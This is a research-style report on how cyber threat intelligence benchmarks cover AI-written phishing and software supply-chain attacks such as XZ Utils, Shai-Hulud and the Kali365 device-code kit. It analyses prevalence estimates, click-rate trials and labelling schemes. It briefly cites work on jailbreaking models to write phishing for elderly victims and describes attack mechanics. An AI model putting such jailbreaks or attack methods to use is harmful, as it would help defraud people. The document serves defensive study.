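Vulnerability databases supply many benchmark questions, but they leave out most phishing because it exploits a reader's trust rather than a software flaw. AI-written phishing is even harder to track because an email normally has no record of whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers therefore have to estimate how common it is, and to test models on it, they must either guess which real messages were written with AI or generate new ones.

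### What AI changes and what stays the same

Even with AI, a phishing attack still needs an address, a pretext, a way to deliver the message, and something for the victim to do, such as open a link, approve a login or pay an invoice. AI makes writing the messages much less work. It can write in languages the attacker doesn't speak, tailor a message using information about the recipient found online, and produce thousands of versions of the same lure. Heiding and Lermen (2025) say in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that a model can also keep up a conversation for days or weeks before asking for money. MITRE's *Generate Content* mentions synthetic voice recordings, and video that attackers alter live during a call.

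AI-powered phishing leaves most of the same technical evidence as earlier phishing. The message has a sender, a link and a domain, and a successful attack leaves logins and mailbox activity in the victim's logs. Only the attacker, and perhaps the AI company, knows the prompt and the name of the model. A phone call leaves even less evidence, since the words are lost unless someone recorded them.

### Estimating how much phishing AI writes

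The best measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda, who analysed unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so any of those emails that a detector flagged as AI-written counted as a false alarm (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). They also generated emails with AI to check how many the detectors caught.

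With both rates, one can correct a raw count:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector flags 2% of the old emails and 80% of emails known to be AI-written. If it flags 41% of this month's spam, the AI-written share is (41 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 50%. A detector's raw count means little without the other two rates.

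The researchers estimated that in April 2025 AI generated at least 51% of the spam in their data, but only about 14% of the business email compromise emails, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. They found signs that attackers used AI to polish their emails and write several versions of the same one. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

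These estimates hold only if human writing has not changed much since 2022. They also cover only emails that Barracuda detected, so the true share is higher if AI helps messages get past its filters. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and AI probably writes more of this mail today.

OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, also overstates Barracuda's result. It extends the majority from spam to all malicious email, although the share for business email compromise was only 14%. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports a stronger claim from the software company Kaseya, which called AI-generated phishing "the baseline" for 2025 and cited industry research with a figure of 83%. That figure can't be compared with Barracuda's unless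 the research counted similar emails and corrected for false alarms.

The 2025 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report found that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in a year, while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable, according to CIO Dive's summary. The email-security company Mimecast says the 2026 edition also reported a doubling. Without the underlying percentages, it is unclear whether the amount doubled again or Verizon repeated the earlier result.

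The volume of phishing doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the messages. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, collects reported emails and web addresses. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports a 40% rise in phishing by text message over one quarter and an 88% rise in business email compromise that asks for wire transfers. AI may have contributed to both increases, but attackers could also have sent more of the same messages.

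### What AI companies see

AI companies can observe how attackers use their models, which victims can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the users' requests to ATT&CK. Malware development was the most common use, with 560 accounts (67%), followed by disguising files or data to avoid detection (65%). Use for phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year.

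This doesn't show that attackers are losing interest in AI-written phishing. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to label, and 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, a programming tool. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the English in an email is much less likely to appear in such a sample. The data also can't include attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

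According to Mimecast's summary of the 2026 Verizon report, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods that attackers used to gain initial access. This figure does not measure the share of phishing that involves AI.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on Google's records of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, including requests for more persuasive business email compromise messages. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, but they tested Gemini 2.0, which is now several generations old.

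### Trials on people

The best-known early trial is by Fred Heiding and colleagues, who released it in 2024. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives click rates for 101 participants in four groups: 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails with human help. With about 25 people per group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 34% to 74%. The trial is therefore good evidence that personalised AI emails beat the control emails, but it can't show that AI equals human experts. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compares AI-written and human-written phishing that seemed to come from inside the organisation, tested on about 9,000 university employees. The AI-written messages could match the human ones, but they weren't tailored to individuals.

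Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalisation on 7,741 staff addresses at a German university. Their software searched the web for each address, summarised the results with small open-weight models, and wrote an email based on the summary, such as a conference invitation. A phishing researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other staff received a generic email, either a password reset based on an old training template or an AI-written survey invitation.

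Among people who received each email, the click rate was 24.2% for the researcher's personalised version, 10.4% for the AI's personalised version, 4.1% for the generic human email and 3.7% for the generic AI email. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for personalised AI emails because they divided by the number sent. They conclude that personalisation with AI almost triples the click rate.

That comparison is slightly unfair. Most people in the generic groups had no public information online, while everyone who got a personalised email did. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, which allows a better comparison:

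| Public information about recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

People with public information clicked on the generic emails about 6% of the time, so personalisation multiplied the rate by about 1.8. The increase is still too large to be due to chance, but it almost disappears for the people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues suggest this may be because the models wrote vaguer emails when they had more material.

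The human emails did better than the AI's, but one expert wrote all the human emails, and the 95% interval around the 24.2% rate runs from about 16% to 33%. The largest model in the workflow had only 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models might close much of the gap. The staff also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

Heiding and Lermen tested phishing on older people, a group that loses a lot of money to fraud. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The click rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for the generic emails at the German university. The researchers call these people "compromised", but they measured only clicks. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

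It also doesn't show which model is most dangerous. Volunteers clicked on 8 of the 91 emails from Meta's models and none of the 33 from GPT, but zero out of 33 is compatible with Meta's rate of about 9%. The emails also used different templates, and the choice of lure can matter as much as the writer. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment on 7,225 students in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% for all the emails. Click rates from separate trials are therefore a poor way to compare AI with human writers.

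Other researchers only ask people what they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses to AI-written messages. On a 100-point scale of convincingness, the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. This supports the modest effect in the German trial, although people may behave differently with their own inbox.

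None of these trials covers voice calls. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that fraudulent texts and calls succeed 40% more often than email phishing, but it doesn't separate AI voices from human ones.

### Kali365 in the benchmarks' sources

Kali365 is a phishing kit that criminals rent for $250 a month. It targets Microsoft 365 accounts and includes AI-written lures. The security company SpyCloud traced its activity back to 15 February 2026, and the FBI publicly warned about it on 21 May.

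The main attack abuses device codes, which let people sign in on televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The victim gets an email that seems to come from a document-sharing service, with a code and instructions to enter it on a genuine Microsoft page, as the FBI explained in ITPro's *FBI warns Microsoft 365 users about another Phishing as a Service attack*. Entering the code approves the attacker's session and gives the attacker tokens to access the account without its password. The phishing kit then helps the attacker search the mailbox for useful conversations, and AI can draft replies.

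| Type of source | Does it record the attack? | Does it record the use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE, NVD and CWE | No | No |
| ATT&CK | Yes, as phishing and as written content | In an example, but not in the label |
| Threat feeds | Some domains and addresses, often late | No |
| Company and government reports | Yes | Yes |
| Logs of a simulated attack | Yes, if someone simulates it | Only if the designers add it |

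The attack exploits no software flaw, so it has no CVE record for a benchmark to use. *Kali365* (Morag, 2026) emphasises that the kit needs no fake login page and that victims complete the extra security check themselves.

Threat feeds also have trouble with this kind of phishing. The Microsoft page can't go on a blocklist, and new phishing domains may not be flagged yet. An analyst at the security company Todyl noticed the same internet address in several fraud investigations and followed it to a working Kali365 site. The site's domain was three days old, and none of the major vendors on VirusTotal had flagged it, according to Todyl's *Kali365 PhaaS*. A benchmark that took its labels from those vendors that day would have counted the domain as harmless.

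The published reports contain enough detail to write test questions. A model could be asked to extract the domains, explain how the attacker got in, or recommend that the firm revoke the stolen tokens. Attribution would be harder because anyone with $250 can rent Kali365, so naming the kit doesn't identify the criminal. The study of failures described earlier found that models often mistake an unusual attack for a familiar one, so a useful question would check whether a model wrongly reports a stolen password.

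### How ATT&CK records the use of AI

ATT&CK covers the delivery of the attack under T1566.002, the entry for spearphishing links in MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), which explicitly includes device-code phishing. Phishing sub-techniques differ by the route the message takes, such as a link or an attachment, so AI-written and human-written emails that use the same route get the same label.

In March 2026 MITRE created another label, T1683.001, for the preparation of written material. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) applies the label to text that attackers write by hand, buy from others or produce with AI. Only two of its eight examples mention AI. One is a breach of Mexican government systems, and the other is Kali365, a kit that MITRE says can use Claude Sonnet to evaluate emails and write replies. If a benchmark asked for the technique, a model could correctly answer T1683.001 without identifying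 the use of AI.

A third label, T1588.007, covers obtaining AI tools, and MITRE names phishing as one of their uses. Kali365 isn't among the label's five examples. Requiring both this label and the one for phishing would narrow the set of attacks, but it could still include attackers who used AI to write malware and wrote the emails by hand.

ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems, has an AI-specific label called *Generate Deepfakes*. It covers synthetic text as well as images, audio and video, and mentions phishing. A benchmark could use this label to mark AI-written messages, but only if someone knew which ones AI had written. MITRE warns that attackers do much of this preparation where the target can't see it.

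The gap is mainly one of labels, and new labels would only partly close it. Guru and colleagues found a related problem with version 18 of ATT&CK. They could match all 13,873 of their observations to it, but it had no identifier for an AI system that runs an attack and decides on the next step by itself. One group had used AI this way to break into government systems, yet its list of 30 techniques resembled the lists for dozens of less dangerous accounts.

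### Datasets of AI-written phishing

To test detectors on AI-written phishing, researchers have mostly generated the messages themselves. They therefore know who or what wrote each message, but not whether real attackers send similar ones.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) shows how much selection can matter. The researchers generated about 300 emails with ChatGPT and Llama, but the models' safety training made many of them unconvincing. They checked the emails by hand and kept 88 (43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama). Real attackers would also discard bad drafts, but they can judge them by how many people respond, whereas the researchers had to rely on their own impression of realism.

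*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) introduces PhishFuzzer, a dataset that combines 3,300 real emails with 19,800 variants written by language models and records where each one came from. It includes phishing, spam and legitimate emails, so a detector can't do well just by treating AI-like writing as a sign of phishing. However, each real email has six variants, so the variety of attacks is closer to that of 3,300 emails than 23,100. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro detected most of the phishing without training on the dataset. Their results depended on whether they saw details such as the sender, and both had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail.

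Detectors often do well on such collections. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a detector trained only on ordinary phishing and harmless emails that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written emails. This suggests that phishing emails share at least some signs whether a person or an AI writes them. In the journal version of the Heiding trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate ones. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, that result would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of 0.8%. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 80 false alarms.

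Commercial filters varied widely in how much AI-written phishing they caught. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three email services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so its filter may have been triggered by the sender or the style rather than the phishing. In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

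These results don't prove that the laboratory detectors would fail on real mail. The links in the German trial led to a harmless training page, which gave the filter less to find than a criminal's site would. The trial's emails also came from newly prepared domains with no history of abuse. A better test would run the same detector on generated emails and recent real ones, but nobody would know for certain which of the real ones AI had written. Barracuda's researchers could only estimate authorship for the real attacks they studied, while these datasets have known authorship but contain artificial attacks.

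### Does it matter who wrote the message?

The benchmarks arguably lose nothing by ignoring whether attackers used AI, because defenders have to stop the attack either way. Pieterse (2026), in *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service*, analysed two phishing kits that criminals had clearly built with AI and found that neither relied on a new technique. If an employee at the engineering firm enters a device code from a fraudulent email, the firm has to revoke the tokens and check the mailbox whether a person or AI wrote the email.

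The objection holds for a large part of threat intelligence work. Extracting domains from a report, assigning an ATT&CK technique to a phishing link and reconstructing a login from logs don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing message. For these tasks, a benchmark with enough ordinary phishing would also cover most AI-written phishing. However, many existing benchmarks contain little phishing of any kind.

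Most AI-written content is harmless, as the email-security company Sublime Security points out, so AI authorship is a poor reason to block an email. Suppose 1% of a firm's mail is malicious, and AI wrote half of the malicious mail and 30% of the rest. If the firm blocked everything AI-written, fewer than 2% of the blocked emails would be malicious. But AI also removes clues that people and filters used to rely on, such as spelling mistakes and wording repeated across emails. A test made of old phishing emails could therefore overstate how well a model detects new ones.

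Grouping messages into campaigns also becomes harder when every recipient gets a different text. Heiding and Lermen expect this to defeat filters that look for known wording. Infrastructure can still reveal a campaign, as the repeated internet address did for Todyl's analyst, and Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have recognised the reused sender names in their trial. A benchmark would make the task unrealistically hard if it supplied only the text of the emails, and too easy if the texts were identical.

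Whether a person or a language model wrote a phishing email affects what analysts can infer about who sent it and how much priority to give it. Awkward phrasing may once have hinted at the attacker's native language, and careful personalisation suggested that someone had put effort into targeting a particular victim. In the German trial, a personalised email cost about three cents and took 45 seconds of computing. An analyst who still treats personalisation as a sign of a determined attacker could give a mass campaign too high a priority, and a model trained on older reports may have learned to do the same.

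Live replies are the clearest exception to the objection. If a target questions an invoice and an AI answers convincingly within seconds, the evidence is spread over a conversation, and the attacker adapts to what the target says. A question based on a single email can't test whether a model would detect the fraud at the third reply. An old email thread isn't enough either if the model must advise the target on what to write next, because the attacker's answer would depend on that advice.

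## Supply-chain compromise

Supply-chain attackers exploit trust that already exists, so they don't have to earn it as phishers do. Most software includes code by many outside authors, who distribute it as packages through registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An attacker who gets malicious code into one popular package can reach every organisation that installs it.

### Forms of attack and their evidence

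| Form | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | Publishes a new package, often under a name like that of a popular one | "colourama", an imitation of the Python package colorama |
| Stolen maintainer account | Publishes a malicious version of a genuine package | Shai-Hulud, 2025 |
| Altered build system | Tampers with the automated process that turns source code into a release | TanStack, 2026 |
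| Poisoned update | Delivers malicious code through a supplier's normal updates | SolarWinds, 2020 |
| Compromised AI model or tool | Plants malicious code in a model file or AI library, or corrupts the training data | Packages tied to Mistral AI, 2026 |

The forms overlap. The attackers on the software company SolarWinds, for instance, altered its build system in order to poison its updates.

Each organisation involved usually has only part of the evidence. The registry records which account published a version and when. The code host, often GitHub, has the source code history and the logs of automated builds. The supplier may know how the attacker got in, and the victims can find out what the malicious code did on their machines. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that even an ideal detector can't recover the whole attack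 from one source if that source never recorded some of the steps. A published report often combines these pieces, so a question based on one tests whether a model can understand the finished reconstruction, without testing whether it could have produced one from the separate evidence.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor with a CVE number

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. The project had a single volunteer maintainer in 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements. By 2023 Jia Tan had become a co-maintainer. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. Another release with the backdoor followed on 9 March.

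The vulnerability record, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, describes how the attack worked. The release archives contained extra build instructions. When someone built the package, these instructions extracted a hidden file and used it to change functions in the compression library. On some Linux systems, the remote login program, sshd, loads that library, so the attacker could have run commands on those systems without a valid login. The extra instructions were not in the public source code, so a reviewer who read only the code on GitHub would have missed them.

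Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. CVE-2024-3094 appeared the same day, with a critical severity rating and the weakness type CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code".

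### Shai-Hulud: a worm in hundreds of packages

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. A researcher at the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that the first infected npm package appeared at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and published them in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change and released new versions of them. Many victims therefore spread the worm through their own packages. A phishing campaign posing as npm had begun days earlier, but it is unclear whether it gave the attackers their first account.

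Sources disagree about who noticed the attack. The security company Socket (2025) credits Daniel dos Santos Pereira, while its competitor StepSecurity credits the GitHub user @franky47. Both people may well have noticed it independently, but if a benchmark question had only one of them as its reference answer, a model that named the other would be scored as wrong.

The number of affected packages also depends on when someone counted. Socket reported more than 40 on 15 September and nearly 500 a day later, while Krebs on Security reported at least 187 on the 16th. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company, which runs npm, removed more than 500. The removals stopped the worm from spreading further, but benchmark writers can now study the infected versions only if someone kept copies.

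On 23 September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*. It advised organisations to return to known safe releases from before 16 September, although the worm had started on 14 September. A model that recommended 14 September as the cutoff would give safer advice, but would be marked wrong if the answer key came from the alert.

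Databases recorded the attack in a separate entry for each package. One entry, GitLab's *MAL-2025-47144* (2025), lists a malicious-package identifier and a GitHub advisory but no CVE number. It describes the worm in two sentences.

A second wave on 24 November compromised 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Further variants followed in 2026.

### When a malicious package gets a CVE number

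Under the CVE Program's rules on malicious code, described earlier, a package like colourama probably can't get a CVE number, because it was malicious from the start. A number is optional for XZ and the packages that Shai-Hulud infected, which were genuine until someone modified them. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes both rules from an earlier version of the document, so they already applied when Shai-Hulud spread. The rules therefore allowed a CVE number for Shai-Hulud, which didn't get one, but did not require it.

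A later attack in the same family did get a CVE record. In six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages by TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript libraries. An outside researcher reported them within 20 minutes (Linsley, *Postmortem*, 2026). The record, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reproduces, appeared the next day. It describes only part of the campaign, which also affected packages tied to UiPath, Mistral AI and OpenSearch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

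Older records followed a looser practice. The fake package node-openssl has a CVE number from 2017, and CIRCL's copy of the advisory includes a CVSS score of 7.5, based on the attack needing no user action and not affecting the integrity of the system. Yet someone has to install the package, and malware that runs on a machine can usually change files as well as read them. CVSS works poorly here because it describes how an attacker exploits a flaw in a product, whereas this package is itself malicious.

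The rules also affect how many records one attack can produce. Members must not assign more than one CVE number to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. On a strict reading, a worm that copies itself into 500 packages could get a single CVE number, even though it could have 500 entries in a database of malicious packages.

### Both attacks in the catalogue-based benchmarks

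| Possible question | XZ Utils | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, root cause | Eligible, with the answer CWE-506 | Too recent |
| CTIBench, severity | Eligible, with the answer 10.0 | Too recent |
| AthenaBench, original 2025 version | Too old | Too recent |
| AthenaBench, refreshed for the right dates | Eligible, with the answer CWE-506 | None without a CVE record |
| AthenaBench, ATT&CK technique | Only a general scenario | Only a general scenario |

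XZ passes the filters described earlier if the dates fit, because its record has a long description and a single CWE entry. It may still not be in CTIBench, which uses only 1,000 records from 2024 for each of these tasks. If it is included, the root-cause question is easy, because the description begins with "malicious code was discovered" and the correct entry is named "Embedded Malicious Code".

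The answer is correct, but it would be the same for a crude fake package like node-openssl. It leaves out the two years of work to gain the maintainer's trust, the difference between the source code and the release archives, and the effect on remote logins. The severity answer also does little to distinguish the attack, since many ordinary flaws score close to 10.

Such questions are also rare. CIRCL's *CWE-506* lists 548 records with this weakness type. Even if all 548 were CVE records from 2026, they would make up about 0.5% of the more than 100,000 published that year by mid-November, and a random draw of 2,000 root-cause questions would contain about 11 of them. The true number must be lower because some of the records are from 2018.

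AthenaBench might exclude the TanStack record, because it drops any record with more than one CWE entry and the attacker combined three weaknesses in an automated build system. If the record listed only CWE-506 (embedded malicious code), it would pass, but the expected answer would omit all three weaknesses.

ATT&CK-based questions do better because they can have supply-chain compromise as the answer. But AthenaBench bases its scenarios on ATT&CK's general description of a technique. A correct answer shows only that a model recognises the type of attack from a short description, not that it could have recognised the XZ backdoor from a slow login.

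### A dataset of 999 incidents

*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) covers supply-chain attacks much more directly. In October 2026, Niloy, of BRAC University in Bangladesh, released descriptions of 999 open-source incidents from 2018 to 2026 in eight package ecosystems, including npm and PyPI. The descriptions come from GitHub advisories, government alerts and databases, suppliers' announcements and security companies' reports. Niloy checked each incident against its source, removed those that described no specific event, and assigned the rest to five categories.

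| Category | Meaning | Incidents | GPT-4 identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A package imitates the name of another | 200 | 100% |
| Trojan Source | Invisible characters make code look different from what it does | 198 | 95% |
| Malicious builds | Code runs when someone installs, builds or imports a package | 224 | 95% |
| Pipeline poisoning | The attacker tampers with automated build and release systems | 192 | 94% |
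| Dependency confusion | A public package takes the place of a company's private one with the same name | 185 | 100% |

GPT-4 chose the right category for 97.0% of the incidents. A simple classifier based on word frequencies got 82.3%, and two language models that Niloy trained on part of the data got 77.5% and 70.5%. Mistral 7B, a small open model that Niloy did not train on the data, got 65.7% on a sample of 200 incidents.

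Niloy concludes that a prompt built around the categories matters more than model size, but the experiment doesn't support this. According to the paper's description of the method, Mistral received the same prompt as GPT-4, so the prompt can't explain the 31-point gap between them. Testing GPT-4 with and without the list of categories would have measured the prompt's effect better.

The word-frequency classifier's success suggests that the descriptions often give away the category. For Trojan Source, one such classifier found 197 of the 198 incidents, more than GPT-4 did, because these descriptions usually mention Unicode or invisible characters. The models also read accounts that someone wrote after working out what had happened. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can sort finished reports, which is useful to a team that receives many, but weak evidence that it can detect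 an attack.

Some entries aren't attacks. One of the paper's examples is a demonstration by two researchers of how invisible characters can deceive programmers, and another is a weakness that researchers disclosed in a project's build process. The categories are also nearly equal in size, so their sizes can't reflect how common each kind of attack is. The paper gives two sets of counts by ecosystem. The first lists 89 Docker incidents, while the second lists 19 and adds up to only 698 across all ecosystems.

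The dataset has no category for stolen maintainer accounts. Shai-Hulud would probably count as a malicious build, because its code ran when someone installed a package. XZ could count as a malicious build or as pipeline poisoning. In both cases the label describes how the code ran but not how the attacker gained control of a trusted package.

### Why agreeing with oneself is not enough

Niloy labelled all 999 incidents alone. To check the labels, Niloy classified 50 of them twice, three days apart, and chose the same category every time. The agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was therefore 1.00. The formula is

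kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed share of matching labels and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Niloy takes the result as confirmation that the categories are clear enough for unambiguous labelling.

It shows that one person applied the same rule twice or remembered the earlier answers. For example, the npm package twilio-npm imitated the name of a genuine package and gave attackers access to a developer's machine when installed, so it fits the definitions of both typosquatting and malicious builds. Niloy gives priority to the name and calls it typosquatting. Another annotator might always give priority to the code that runs during installation.

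If 10 of the 50 incidents are like this, each annotator would agree perfectly with their own earlier labels, but the two would agree with each other on only 40. With five equally common categories, chance agreement is 0.2, so kappa between them would be (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. Agreement was 0.67 and 0.68 in the two studies described earlier in which separate people applied ATT&CK labels.

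The sample is also small, so finding no changes in 50 labels is compatible with a true change rate of about 6%, or about 60 labels in the whole dataset. Niloy acknowledges that using a single annotator may have introduced bias, particularly in choosing between malicious builds and pipeline poisoning. A second person could help measure that bias with little effort by independently labeling even 100 incidents.

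### Databases of malicious packages

| Source | Packages malicious from the start | Hijacked packages | How the attack happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE and NVD | Rarely | Sometimes | Briefly |
| GitHub advisories and malicious-package databases | Yes | Yes | Usually briefly |
| Company reports and post-mortems | Some | Mainly large attacks | Often in detail |

Malicious-package databases cover much of what the CVE rules leave out, but studies disagree about how much the databases overlap. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) found that 80% of malicious packages appeared in only one of its sources and 10% in more than three. *IntelliRadar* (2024) compared the researchers' own collection with three other databases and found that 10,122 of the collection's npm packages, or 83%, were also in the other three.

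Copying between databases probably explains much of the difference. *IntelliRadar* attributes the npm overlap to GitHub, whose advisories the other databases use as a source. For PyPI, no package appeared in all four databases, although the three other than GitHub's shared 6,107. Four matching npm records may therefore come from a single judgement, and a benchmark that treats them as independent confirmation could count one mistake four times.

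Advisories don't cover every malicious package. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported on eight malicious packages, some without an advisory, that developers had downloaded more than 40,000 times in total.

Benchmark writers must also decide what counts as one case. A worm called ChainDrop hit npm in August 2026. Muncaster (2026) reported over 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar reported over 1,300 the same day in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. A benchmark with one question per package could contain hundreds of nearly identical questions about this attack.

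Public records of compromised AI models are much scarcer. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) describes the AI Vulnerability Database, which has categories for compromised models and compromised AI software. Its website showed only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports across all categories. The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it records any harm that involves AI, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. Neither database is a good basis for a test of supply-chain attacks on AI systems.

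### From one bad package to a whole compromise

Suppose a developer at the engineering firm installed a package infected with Shai-Hulud. Recognising the package as malicious is a limited task, since an analyst or a model can look at its code and find an installation script that searches for passwords.

Reconstructing the compromise is much harder. The firm needs to know which passwords the worm published, and whether it used the developer's npm token to infect the firm's own packages. If it did, the firm needs to warn its customers. To trace the attack back, someone has to find out which account released the infected version and how the attackers got control of that account. The firm's logs contain only some of this information, and npm, GitHub and the package's maintainer have the rest.

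A lesson from one attack may also mislead an investigator in the next. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub urged projects to adopt "trusted publishing", in which a build system proves its identity for each release and needs no stored npm token. The TanStack attacker instead took a temporary credential from the build system's memory and released the malware under TanStack's trusted identity. Linsley reports that nobody had stolen an npm token, so a model that had learned from reports on Shai-Hulud to look for a stolen token would have searched in the wrong place.

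A few benchmarks test parts of this work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models a copy of a hacked server's disk, along with security alerts and scan results. The models must work out what happened and write a plan to repair the damage. One of the ten scenarios is an npm worm that steals passwords and spreads. The researchers chose the scenarios to resemble the mix of attacks in 372 real compromised cloud servers, so the share of supply-chain attacks in *SecRespond* has a better basis than in most benchmarks.

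The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% over the ten scenarios, and no model found and repaired everything in any of them. The worm scenario makes up only a tenth of that average. It also shows the attack only as it appears on one server, so a model can see what the worm did there but can't examine the registry's records or other victims' machines.

Wang and colleagues give it the ATT&CK label T1195.002, for compromised software, but T1195.001, for compromised software dependencies, seems to fit an npm package at least as well. An exact-match benchmark would count only one of them as correct.

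*VEX-Bench* (2026), which has "software supply chain" in its title, tests whether models can judge if attackers could exploit a known flaw that a program has inherited from an outside component. This requires tracing code across several projects, which would also help in investigating a supply-chain compromise. However, the benchmark does not cover such compromises, because nobody has tampered with the component.

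No published benchmark appears to give a model separate records from a registry, a code host, a supplier and a victim and require it to reconstruct one attack from all four. Some existing benchmarks have methods that would suit this task. *DiagChain* gives separate scores for finding evidence, grouping it, ordering it and naming who was responsible, so it can show at which step a model fails. *APTInvestBench* (2026) varies the logs available to the model, much as an investigator may have records from some organisations but not others.

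## What broader coverage would require

No benchmark can cover every attack, so its makers have to decide which attacks the score should represent. Bean and colleagues recommend defining what the test measures and what it leaves out, then choosing questions that represent what it measures. Many makers instead start with the data they have and work out afterwards what the score means. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, adds that makers should name the decision the score is meant to inform. It warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of its subject.

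### A claim and a list of cases

Suppose an association of manufacturers wants to know whether its members can rely on a model during the first day after an attack. It could claim that the score estimates how often the model gives an acceptable answer from evidence in English or the local language. The claim would cover attacks discovered between July 2025 and June 2026 on manufacturers with 50 to 1,000 employees in Germany, Italy and Poland.

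The sampling frame is then a list of such attacks. The association could compile it from its members' own records, insurers' claims and the files of companies that investigate intrusions, then draw cases at random within each type of attack. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The list would still lack attacks that nobody noticed. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises researchers to state the conditions under which a result would not hold, and that statement should include undetected attacks.

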